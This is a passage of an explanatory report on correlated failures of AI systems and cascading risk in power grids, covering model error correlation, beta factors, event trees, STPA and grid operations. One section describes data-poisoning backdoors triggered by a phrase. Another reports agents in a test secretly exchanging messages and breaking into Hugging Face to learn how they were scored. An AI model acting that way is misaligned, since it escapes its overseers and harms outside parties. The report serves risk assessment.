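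Several of Kohli's models were already old by 2026. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different developer. The models had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs, and they were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Five small open-weight models were right only 66 per cent of the time, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

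Assessors should be careful with ratios like 7.7, because the largest possible ratio depends on how often the models err. Two models that each err 8 per cent of the time can err together at most 12.5 times as often as independence predicts, even if they share every error. If they each erred 1 per cent of the time, the limit would be 100. Multiplying a small estimate that assumes independence by 7.7 could therefore still leave it far too low.

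The errors of the most capable models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small models. Based on the average accuracies in Hossain and colleagues, a capable model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8 per cent of cases, and two capable models on about 5.5 per cent. A small model reviewing a capable model's decisions could therefore catch slightly more mistakes than a second capable model would. But it would also block far more safe orders, and engineers who see constant false alarms may start to ignore them.

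Programs written by AI agents can also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 screening tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents had made the same geometric mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages.

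Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, roughly a threefold reduction. The reduction for the students' programs in 1986 was seventeenfold.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30 per cent. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

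Errors are harder to define for open-ended tasks. According to Kohli, the 2025 study *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, found strikingly similar outputs within and across model families. Similar answers aren't necessarily wrong, but if several power companies asked different assistants for a plan to restore service after a storm, they might all get much the same plan, along with any flaw in it.

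### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

One objection to these studies is that models' failures may be correlated because some questions are hard for everyone, not because the models are similar.

Kohli tested whether question difficulty explains the correlation, using data with 100 human answers to each question and treating disagreement among the humans as a sign of difficulty. When he shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains only a small part of the original correlation. Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models got them right and found that models were only slightly more similar on the hardest ones.

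When Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between capable models barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This check is weaker than it looks because they measured difficulty by the small models' errors, which were almost unrelated to the capable models' errors.

For an assessor, though, shared failures caused by difficulty are part of the risk. If the assistant and the reviewer both fail because an order is hard, the company still gets an unsafe order, as Eckhardt and Lee's model implies. Knowing how much difficulty contributes helps in choosing a remedy and in deciding whether a result applies elsewhere, since a control room may have more or fewer hard cases than the test.

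Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem. Suppose two models err independently on 5 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and 5 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong. A correct model is marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. Each model then appears wrong on 9.5 per cent of questions, and both appear wrong on 4.75 per cent. The measured correlation is 0.45, almost the same as in the opening example, although the true correlation is zero.

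Bad labels could have made the 0.56 for the three leading models somewhat too high. When Hossain and colleagues randomly changed between 1 and 10 per cent of the labels in their data, the correlation moved only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they did this for the small models, which were wrong more than a third of the time, and bad labels affect results much more when models are rarely wrong. They also used the newer version of a benchmark, which Kohli avoided because language models had helped to produce some of its labels. At their error rates, each pair of these leading models would share only about 19 errors in the 400 cases, so a few people could recheck them all in a day.

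The way a test is run can also create patterns in errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, which might indicate missing knowledge. Within one model, these groups appeared only when the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond general skill came from a tendency to choose certain answer letters, mostly in a single small model. An assessor should therefore vary the prompts and shuffle the answer options. When Kohli changed the wording and reversed the labels, the effective number of votes stayed at about 2.2.

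*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. When an event that everyone reasonably considered unlikely happens, every forecaster has a large error in the same direction. Such events probably explain some of the 0.77, although human forecasters face them too.

The combined evidence makes independent failure a poor default assumption for language models, even those from different developers. How strongly their failures are correlated is much less certain. Nobody has shown what causes the correlation, though overlapping training data is an obvious candidate.

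### Causes that an attacker can exploit

An attacker can deliberately write a document to mislead one model, and the same document may mislead another, because models trained on similar text can have similar weaknesses. The attacker can also practise on an open-weight model without the target company noticing.

Attackers may also be able to plant a weakness during training. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute trained models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

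Developers collect much of their training data from the same public websites, so the same few hundred documents could end up in several companies' models, though the experiment didn't test this. It planted a fairly harmless behaviour in models much smaller than today's leading ones, so it is unclear whether an attacker could plant something subtler, such as a tendency to approve a certain kind of switching order.

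Ordinary testing is unlikely to find either weakness. Two models with the same hidden trigger phrase could show no correlation in their failures across a million normal cases, then fail together whenever an attacker used the phrase. Correlation measured in ordinary testing therefore covers only accidental failures, and the assessor has to consider attacks separately.

### When copies of a model influence each other

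In all these studies, each model answers alone. Agents that run for hours and can write files may also affect one another.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

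The fact that about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined doesn't prove dependence, because about 700 would also join if each decided separately with a 58 per cent chance of joining. The messages are much better evidence of dependence, because they let one agent's discovery or plan reach the others. The agents also had similar instructions and the same test to pass, so the incident probably combined a common cause with a cascade. About 500 agents didn't join, so similar agents won't always do the same thing.

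This was a single incident in a test of hacking skills, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate for AI operators in a power grid. It does show that copies that are supposed to run separately can still influence each other. If the transmission company used one copy of its assistant for each region, and every copy could read and write incident tickets, one copy's mistaken conclusion could spread to the rest through the tickets. The assessor should look for every place where one AI system can leave text that another will read.

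### What a test without joint failures can show

Suppose the company tests two barriers on n unsafe orders and they never both miss the same one. If the true rate of joint misses is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that would still produce it at least 5 per cent of the time is approximately

q = 3 / n.

At this 95 per cent confidence level, it takes about three million trials without a joint miss to show that the rate is below one in a million. At 99 per cent, it takes 4.6 million. If one joint miss occurs in n trials, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n.

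One program in Ron and colleagues' experiment shows how little a short test can rule out. It passed all 200 screening tests, then failed on 10,469 of the million inputs, or about 1 per cent. After 200 clean tests, the rule allows for a failure rate of up to 1.5 per cent. A program that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 13 per cent chance of passing all 200 tests.

The trials must also be independent and representative. Three million orders generated from 500 templates may contain little more information than the 500 templates. When a developer updates its model, results for the old version may no longer apply, so a company whose models update automatically might never finish a long test.

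The conditional failure rate is much easier to measure. The company can run the assistant in a simulator until it has proposed 200 unsafe orders, for example, then give those orders to the reviewer. If the reviewer misses 30, its conditional miss rate is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence range of about 11 to 21 per cent. This test can't establish a rate of one in a million, but it is enough to reject an assumed miss rate of 1 per cent.

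### From a correlation to a range of beta values

If two barriers each fail with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Setting this equal to the beta-factor formula for two barriers gives the matching value of β. When failures are rare, β nearly equals ρ. In the opening example, where each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.44 corresponds to a β of about 0.47.

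Suppose the transmission company adds a second AI reviewer and wants to know how much protection the two reviewers give between them. As before, the assistant proposes 20 unsafe orders a year. Each reviewer misses 1 in 100 of them, a figure the company now has to measure on the assistant's own mistakes. The published correlations give very different answers:

| Models whose errors were compared | ρ, and approximately β | One unsafe order passes both reviewers in about |
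|---|---|---|
| None (independence assumed) | 0 | 500 years |
| A leading model and a small open-weight one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 63 years |
| Small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.20 | 24 years |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 13 years |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 9 years |

A β between 0.4 and 0.6 seems a reasonable starting range for two capable models from different developers. The assessor should calculate the risk at both ends. If the company would make the same decision either way, it doesn't need a better estimate. The range applies only to the AI reviewers. The power-flow check and the human approver fail for different reasons and need their own estimates.

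The true value in a control room could lie outside this range. The models in these studies were wrong on roughly 8 to 40 per cent of cases, while the company hopes for about 1 per cent, and two models may share these rarer errors either more or less often than they share common ones. Most benchmark questions contain everything the model needs, but in the control room both models consult the same manuals and topology database, which adds a shared cause of error that the benchmarks don't have. On the other hand, reviewing switching orders is a narrow task, and it may be possible to instruct two reviewers to check quite different things.

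The company should therefore replace the published figures with its own as soon as it can. It could replay past orders through both reviewers, adding known problems such as an out-of-date topology entry. Experienced engineers should decide which orders were unsafe without seeing the models' answers. The company should count orders processed after each model update separately, because reviewers that used to make different mistakes may start making the same ones.

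## Tracing how one failure leads to others

After the transmission company estimates how often unsafe orders get past its barriers, it still has to estimate how much harm they would do. Many may do no more than trip one line, while a few could black out a region. To estimate the harm, the assessor has to follow a failure from one system to the next.

### Four kinds of connection

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* sorts the connections between infrastructures into four kinds. Petit and Lewis (2015), of Argonne National Laboratory, use the same paper's preliminary distinction between dependency and interdependency. A dependency means that one infrastructure relies on another or is influenced by it, as an office relies on electricity. An interdependency runs both ways, so a failure can return to where it began. For example, a power grid and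 the phone network its repair crews use are interdependent if each needs the other.

Penn State World Campus, which reproduces long excerpts from the paper for a course on health care, gives the definitions and these examples:

- Physical: each infrastructure needs something material that the other produces. A railway delivers coal to a power station, and the station supplies the railway with electricity.
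- Cyber: an infrastructure's state depends on information that reaches it through computers and networks. Power grids depend in this way on their control systems.
- Geographic: one local event can change the state of several infrastructures. A power line and a fibre-optic cable may hang under the same bridge.
- Logical: the connection works in some other way, often through human decisions. When petrol is cheap, more people drive on holiday and the highways fill up.

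The geographic kind differs from the others because nothing passes between the two systems. If the bridge collapses, the loss of the power line and the cable is a common-cause failure, not a cascade.

Logical connections get the least attention. Most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber connections and, to a lesser extent, geographic ones, according to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) at George Mason University. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, add that researchers have hardly explored how to measure logical connections. This gap matters more when AI operators take over decisions that people used to make. For example, Darius and colleagues construct a smart-grid scenario in which AI trading agents herd and make the energy market volatile.

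A shared base model doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. Two power companies whose assistants run on the same model may exchange nothing and be a thousand kilometres apart. The model connects them much as the bridge connects the line and the cable, but the connection wouldn't appear on a map. Thapa and colleagues warn that common models, shared software and synchronised automation can create paths for failure that purely physical models of interdependency don't reveal. To cover these cases, the assessor can add "shared supplier" as a fifth kind.

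Mapping these connections requires only the inventory and some interviews with staff. The map shows where a failure could spread, but not how likely it is to spread there or how far it would get.

### The average size of a cascade

The simplest cascade model has one number, m, which is how many further failures each failure causes on average. One initial failure causes m others, those cause m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

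1 + m + m² + m³ + ... = 1/(1 − m).

With m = 0.5, one failure leads to a total of 2 on average, including the first. With m = 0.9, the average total is 10.

A company can estimate m from its fault log by dividing the number of failures caused by another failure by the total number of failures. If 100 of the 200 failures in a log were caused by others, m is 0.5. Somebody has to decide which failures caused which, usually from their timing and location, but two failures a minute apart may be unrelated.

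The model also shows how common causes and compounding work together. A common cause raises the number of initial failures, and compounding can raise m, for instance when a phone outage keeps crews from isolating a fault.

| Failures at the start | Expected total if m = 0.5 | Expected total if m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 |

In this example, ten simultaneous failures make the total 10 times as large, the higher m makes it 5 times as large, and both together make it 50 times as large.

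The average can mislead a company that has seen only a few cascades. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = 0.9. About 41 per cent of initial failures then cause no others, but about 2 per cent grow into cascades of 100 or more failures. A company that had seen only 20 cascades, all small, could easily think it was much safer than it is.

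The estimate is also very sensitive to small changes in m when m is close to 1. Raising m from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the expected total from 10 to 20, and few fault logs are good enough to distinguish those values. Treating m as constant is doubtful if each failure makes the next more likely, as Dobson argues. If m is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade may continue until everything that can fail has failed.

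### Simulating a cascade on a network

Unlike the single number m, network models give information about where a cascade would go, because they represent each substation or computer as a node and each connection as a link.

Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai published an influential model of overload in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002). It works in four steps:

1. Assume that traffic between every pair of nodes takes the shortest path, and count the paths through each node. This count is the node's load.
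2. Give each node a capacity of (1 + α) times its initial load, where α is its spare margin. With α = 0.2, a node with a load of 100 can carry up to 120.
3. Remove one node and work out the shortest paths again. Traffic that went through the missing node now goes through others.
4. Remove every node whose new load exceeds its capacity, and repeat until no more nodes fail.

In these simulations, networks in which a few nodes carry most of the load usually survived losing a random node, but could break into small pieces after losing one of the most heavily loaded nodes.

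In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied two networks in which every node depends on a partner in the other network. For example, a substation might depend on a communications node that it powers. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. Removing some nodes from the first network therefore disables their partners in the second. This cuts off other nodes in the second network, which disables their partners in the first.

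A very large random network with an average of four links per node keeps a main connected part until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes, and this part shrinks gradually. Two such networks, when coupled, collapse once the first has lost about 39 per cent of its nodes. Just before that point, about 31 per cent of all nodes still work, but slightly more damage leaves almost none working. If real infrastructures behaved like this, engineers who watched the number of working nodes would get little warning.

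Coupling can also turn highly connected hubs from a strength into a weakness. Hubs help hold a single network together when random nodes fail, but in a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner that is easy to cut off. Members of the same group later found that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can work without their partners. This supports simple measures such as batteries at phone masts and manual controls at substations.

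#### The objection from power engineers

Electricity divides among all available paths, with more flowing where there is less resistance, so the loss of one line can overload another far away.

Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack tested how much this matters in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010). They simulated random failures and deliberate attacks in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. For each simulation, they calculated two measures based only on the pattern of connections, and the size of the blackout in a model that includes electrical flows. The measures showed some similar overall trends but were only mildly correlated for individual simulations. Which attack looked worst depended on the measure. The researchers concluded that purely topological measures can be misleading.

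The comparison was with another simplified model, not with actual blackouts, so it doesn't show that the flow model was right. The physical argument is still strong. Coupled-network models also have a weakness when applied to power grids, because a substation that loses its communications normally keeps carrying electricity.

A transmission company should therefore use a power-flow simulation for its lines. Topological models seem more suitable for data connections, where a program can stop if a file it needs is missing. The simulation needs detailed grid data, which companies tend to keep confidential. Like the company's power-flow check, it depends on correct topology data.

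None of these models includes decision-makers, but an AI operator that reacts within seconds might stop a cascade or spread it. Agent-based models simulate the actions of many separate decision-makers, though the results depend heavily on how the analyst assumes each one behaves.

### Event trees and the cost of compounding

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to a 1975 study of US nuclear reactors. An event tree starts with one event and branches each time a safeguard can succeed or fail. The analyst gives each branch a probability, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and adds the results for paths that end in the same outcome. A fault tree starts with the outcome and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

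The event tree for the transmission company begins with an unsafe order from the AI assistant. The first branch is whether all three barriers miss it. The second is whether the control room's contingency analysis is working. This software repeatedly simulates the loss of each important line or generator and warns engineers if the rest of the grid couldn't cope. The last branch is whether a wide outage follows.

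As before, the numbers are illustrative. If the contingency analysis works, an executed unsafe order starts a wide outage with probability 0.05, because engineers can usually see the danger and reduce the load in time. If bad topology data have also made the analysis miss the danger, the probability is 0.5, because the engineers don't know that one more failure would spread. The assistant still proposes 20 unsafe orders a year, and the joint miss rate is one in a million if the barriers are independent or one in 1,000 if β = 0.1.

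| Assumption | Unsafe orders executed per year | Chance that one starts a wide outage | Wide outages per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers fail independently | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 1 in a million |
| Barriers share a cause, but contingency analysis works | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The shared cause also blinds contingency analysis | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 in 100 |

The estimated risk rises by a factor of 10,000. Correlation between the barriers contributes a factor of 1,000, and compounding contributes the other 10.

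The factor of 10 depends on the same bad data causing both problems. Suppose the contingency analysis instead failed 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons. The average chance of a wide outage would then be 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0545, which is barely higher than 0.05. A safeguard can fail quite often without adding much risk, provided it doesn't tend to fail at the same time as other parts of the system.

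The last row of the table assumes that bad topology data cause all the shared misses. If they cause only half, and the contingency analysis works in the other half, the risk is about 1 in 180 a year. Even without knowing the exact share, the company can see that a separate source of line data for the contingency analysis would be valuable. In this example, it would cut the risk to 1 in 1,000 without any change to the three barriers.

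A fault tree shows the same weakness if the analyst includes the topology database that the AI reviewer, the power-flow check and the human approver all depend on. One error in that database is enough to let an unsafe order through. If the tree leaves the database out, the order appears to get through only when all three checks fail separately. Engineers call a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the outcome a minimal cut set, and a set with only one failure deserves attention first.

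Both kinds of tree can represent dependence, but only if the analyst knows about it and draws it. Trees also grow quickly. An event tree with ten yes-or-no branches has up to 1,024 paths. Event trees cover only the starting events the analyst has listed.

### Reasoning in both directions with Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box is an event or condition and each arrow shows that one influences another. Each box has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the boxes that point to it. Jackson and colleagues see the method's main advantages as making dependencies explicit and letting analysts update their estimates when new evidence arrives.

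For the transmission company, the box for bad topology data has arrows to all three barriers and the contingency analysis. Suppose bad data affect one unsafe order in 1,000 and always cause the barriers and the analysis to fail. The analysis also fails 1 per cent of the time for other reasons.

Now an engineer notices that the contingency analysis is giving wrong results. By Bayes' rule, the probability that bad topology data are the reason is

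0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.09.

The chance that all three barriers miss the next unsafe order has therefore risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11. The estimate changed because a failure elsewhere provided evidence about the barriers, even though nobody has retested them. Given this higher risk, the company could set a rule that the assistant may not issue switching orders until someone has explained the fault in the contingency analysis. An event tree with the same probabilities could be used for the same calculation, but a Bayesian network makes it much easier when there are dozens of connected conditions.

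The probability tables can become very large. A yes-or-no box with three arrows pointing to it needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten arrows needs 1,024. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, as Jackson and colleagues note. A grid and a data centre form a loop if the grid powers the data centre and the data centre helps to run the grid. The analyst can get around this by giving each system a separate box for each hour, but that multiplies the number of probabilities.

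Experts often have to supply those numbers, and their guesses about how one quantity depends on another are especially weak. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that could be correlated. Most current AI risk models assume the quantities are independent, an assumption the researchers say is rarely justified. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and focuses on AI misuse and loss of control rather than infrastructure, but the same count of pairs applies to infrastructure models.

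Some workshop participants doubted that adding detail to a model helps when the data are poor, because a complicated model can look precise even when it is based on guesses. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models with different structures. If two models disagree about the size of the risk but agree on which safeguard reduces it most, the company can act on that ranking. That agreement is reassuring only if it doesn't come from a shared mistake, such as leaving out the topology database.

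### Accidents in which nothing has failed

The trees and networks described so far all start with something going wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, instead treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts use it to look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, even if every component works as intended.

Suppose the transmission company has a second AI operator, which keeps the flow on a line into a town below the line's limit of 500 megawatts (MW). It does this by sending discharge requests to a privately owned battery in the town. The battery's owner runs separate software that recharges the battery whenever no request is active, so that it is full by night.

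The analysis has four steps. First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a blackout in the town, and the hazard is a flow above 500 MW.

Second, they draw the control structure. The AI operator sends requests to the battery, the battery changes the flow on the line, and a meter reports the flow back to the AI operator. The diagram also includes the owner's software, which controls the same battery, and the engineer who supervises the AI operator. Every controller has what Leveson calls a process model, its picture of the system it controls.

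Third, the analysts take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four possibilities:

| Unsafe control | Example for the request to discharge |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | The AI operator makes no request while the line carries 530 MW |
| The controller gives the command | The town is exporting wind power at the line's limit, and the battery adds to it |
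| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The request arrives after the line has overheated |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The AI operator ends the request while a recharge would overload the line |

Fourth, they look for reasons why each unsafe command might occur. The last row leads to a surprising one. At 6 p.m. the line would carry 530 MW, so the AI operator asks the battery for 60 MW and the flow drops to 470 MW. By 7 p.m. demand in the town has fallen by 50 MW, so the line would carry only 480 MW without the battery. The AI operator correctly ends the request. The owner's software then starts to recharge the battery at 60 MW, and the flow rises to 540 MW, a larger overload than the one the AI operator was trying to prevent.

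The meter was accurate, the battery responded correctly to commands, and both programs followed their instructions, so testing the reliability of each component separately would probably have found nothing wrong. The flaw is that the AI operator's process model doesn't include the recharging rule. A better AI model might infer the rule, but it is safer to set a firm limit, such as a ban on recharging while the rest of the town's demand puts more than 440 MW on the line.

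STPA needs no failure statistics, which is a great advantage when analyzing new AI systems. It does need people who know how the control room works, including which commands each system can send and what information it receives. An AI operator makes part of the analysis harder because nobody can directly read how a language model represents the state of the grid. Analysts should therefore consider every command that the inventory lists for the AI operator.

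The method doesn't estimate probabilities, so it can produce a long list of dangerous scenarios without showing which ones are likely. It also depends on the analysts' diagram. If they leave out the battery owner's software, they won't find the accident. Leveson and John Thomas write in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that, in comparisons, the method found the same scenarios as older methods and many more. But they are its leading advocates, and finding more scenarios doesn't necessarily make an analysis better.

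### Adapting nuclear methods to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a wider practice used in nuclear power and spaceflight, combines trees, failure data and expert judgement to estimate risk. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI systems. Conventional PRA works best when engineers can divide a machine into parts with known failure rates, which they can't do with a large neural network.

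Under the proposal, assessors first list what the AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. For each item, they look for hazards that arise when the system fails at its job or succeeds at something nobody wanted. They then trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from serious harms to the conditions that would allow them.

Assessors can use a list of "propagation operators", general ways that harm spreads or grows, to find less obvious paths. In one example, an AI system makes biased medical diagnoses. The harm spreads through correlation as other hospitals adopt similar models, and becomes harder to reverse as medical practice comes to rely on them.

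Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, from better than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, instead of estimating an exact probability. They also assign it one of six severity levels and write down their evidence and assumptions. If estimates within a team differ widely, the assessors compare their reasoning and then use the highest estimate that remains. The proposal's spreadsheet converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level and shows the highest one for each part of the system.

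Wide bands suit evidence this weak. They should also be narrow enough to separate a risk of one in a million from one in 100, which the transmission company would confuse by assuming independence. Reporting only the highest risk level hides how many scenarios there are. Ten separate paths to a blackout get the same level as one, even if all ten start with the same database.

There is little evidence about how well the method works. Wisakanto and colleagues report that experts reviewed it favourably during its development, and say the spreadsheet is undergoing "initial user testing". The reviewers liked the breakdown of complex scenarios and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors' judgement. No independent test appears to have been published. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is a co-author of that paper. Wisakanto and colleagues expect that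 results may not be perfectly reproducible, so a useful first test would be to have two teams assess the same AI system separately and compare their bands.

The proposal mainly assesses one AI system at a time, and it lists methods for correlated failures across several systems among the most important things still to develop. The transmission company could use the likelihood bands and the record of assumptions now, but it would have to add its own analysis of shared causes.

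### Choosing among the methods

A company with limited time could begin with the map of connections and STPA, since neither needs failure data. It could then draw event trees for the worst scenarios and build a Bayesian network only where several of those trees share a cause. The simulations are worth the effort when the company has good data and needs to know how far a failure would spread.

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Main blind spot |
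|---|---|---|---|
| Map of interdependencies | Where could a failure go? | Inventory and staff interviews | Likelihood and size |
| Simple cascade model (m) | How large is a cascade on average? | A log that links each failure to its cause | Location, and changes in m as the system weakens |
| Topological network model | Which nodes hold the network together? | A map of nodes and links | How electricity actually flows |
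| Power-flow simulation | Which lines would overload next? | Detailed and correct grid data | Errors in the topology, and decisions by people and AI operators |
| Agent-based model | What happens when many decision-makers react to each other? | Rules for how each one behaves | Behaviour the analyst didn't assume |
| Event tree or fault tree | How likely is this chain of failures? | A list of starting events and conditional probabilities | Events and shared causes that nobody listed |
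| Bayesian network | What does one failure reveal about the others? | Probability tables for every dependence | Feedback loops, and guesses that look precise |
| STPA | Which commands are dangerous even if nothing breaks? | A diagram of who controls what, and with what information | Probability, and controllers missing from the diagram |
| PRA for AI | How serious are the risks from this AI system, roughly? | Expert judgement and any test results | Correlated failures across several AI systems |

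## Assessing a power grid

Power grids are a good first test of these methods because engineers already plan for equipment failures under a strict rule. The rule works well when one thing fails at a time but gives much less protection against failures with a shared cause.

### The N-1 rule and what it leaves out

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators must match what customers use at every moment. The grid's frequency, which should be 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe, falls when customers use more than generators supply and rises when they use less. If it moves too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which can make the imbalance worse. Voltage also has to stay within limits, but it varies from place to place, so one region can have a dangerous voltage while the grid's frequency is normal.

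The N-1 rule requires a grid with N elements in service to survive the loss of any one of them, usually a line, a transformer or a generator. Contingency analysis software checks this, typically every few minutes. After a real loss, the grid may not be able to survive another, so engineers have to adjust it until it can, usually within 30 minutes. Grid companies also hold generation in reserve to cover a large sudden loss. Continental Europe keeps about 3,000 MW, enough to replace two big nuclear units.

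Planning standards do include some joint failures, such as the loss of two circuits that hang on the same tower. But nobody can simulate every combination. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 single losses, 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million sets of three. The assessor has to pick the combinations that have a shared cause, and four kinds are easy to miss:

- Many small units. One solar farm is too small to matter, but a hundred with the same protection setting can disconnect in the same second.
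- Customers. Engineers have traditionally worried more about losing supply than about losing demand, though a sudden loss of demand also upsets the balance.
- Software and data. Contingency analysis simulates the grid as it appears in the company's data, which may be wrong.
- Attacks. An intruder who has one password that works at 30 sites doesn't have to stop at the first.

### What AI does in control rooms

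Most AI in control rooms gives advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, published in 2025 by ERCOT, the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, lists only two machine-learning tools in use there. One forecasts how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. The other flags unusual market prices. ERCOT sees LLMs as possible supporting tools under expert oversight, and lists their weaknesses as limited training data about power systems, a lack of safety guardrails, poor adaptation to physical principles, and cybersecurity risks.

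Other US grid organisations are starting with office work. California's CAISO arranged in 2025 to test generative AI that reads reports of planned equipment outages, which engineers otherwise go through by hand. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, is working with Google on AI to speed up the processing of applications to connect new power plants. A mistake in processing an application could delay a power plant, but it couldn't open a circuit breaker on the grid.

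Advice can still spread an error, and the damage depends on the task:

| Use of AI | Usual access | What a shared error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand, wind and sun | Advise | Leave neighbouring grids short of power in the same hour |
| Outage planning | Advise | Send two lines that back each other up for repair together |
| Alarm triage (ranking and grouping alarms) | Advise | Hide the one alarm that matters |
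| Operator assistant | Advise | Give engineers at several companies the same bad recommendation |
| Control of batteries, chargers and thermostats | Act alone | Move a large amount of power at once |

The risk in the first row may be the most likely to cause trouble soon. Suppose the operators of two neighbouring grids each plan to import 1,000 MW from the other if the wind drops. If both use the same weather feed and it fails to forecast a calm evening, each will request power when the other has none to spare.

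Direct control by AI is more common outside the control room. Tesla, for example, sells software called Autobidder that decides when large batteries charge and when they sell power. Inside the control room, direct AI control is mostly a research topic. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have worked on HADREC, a system that learns by trial and error to take emergency actions in real time. Conventional automatic protection already disconnects lines and customers within seconds, but it follows fixed rules that engineers can read in advance, which they can't do with a learned policy.

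ERCOT hopes to go beyond its current tools and expects AI-driven automation to reduce manual errors and improve real-time control. An assessor should therefore record the date beside each access level, since a tool that only gives advice this year may be sending commands in two years.

#### What the reliability regulator has asked for

NERC's white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treats AI as an aid to human operators. The risks it lists include poor data, results that nobody can explain, new openings for attackers, and staff who rely on the tool too much. The remedies are mostly sensible, routine measures, such as testing, training, monitoring, and keeping a person responsible for the decision. In comments to the US Department of Energy, NERC focused on AI's benefits but committed to identifying and monitoring the risks.

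A company that follows this advice will probably have a better forecasting tool, but it still won't know whether other companies bought the same one. NERC is well placed to find out because it already collects data from the whole industry.

NERC's binding standards apply whatever software a company uses. They require certified human operators and an assessment of the grid's real-time condition at least every 30 minutes. A major reason for these requirements was a blackout in which the people running the grid didn't know its condition.

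### 2003: engineers who couldn't see the grid

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force traced the blackout to northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the lines and a regional organisation, MISO, monitored the wider area.

1. At 12:15 MISO's state estimator, which turns thousands of meter readings into one consistent picture of the grid, began to give bad results because it had the wrong status for a line. An analyst fixed the problem but forgot to switch the program back to automatic.
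2. At 14:14 FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled. Nothing on the engineers' screens told them. The main server failed at 14:41, and the stalled program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.
3. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three major lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall, and disconnected. All three were carrying less than their rated limits.
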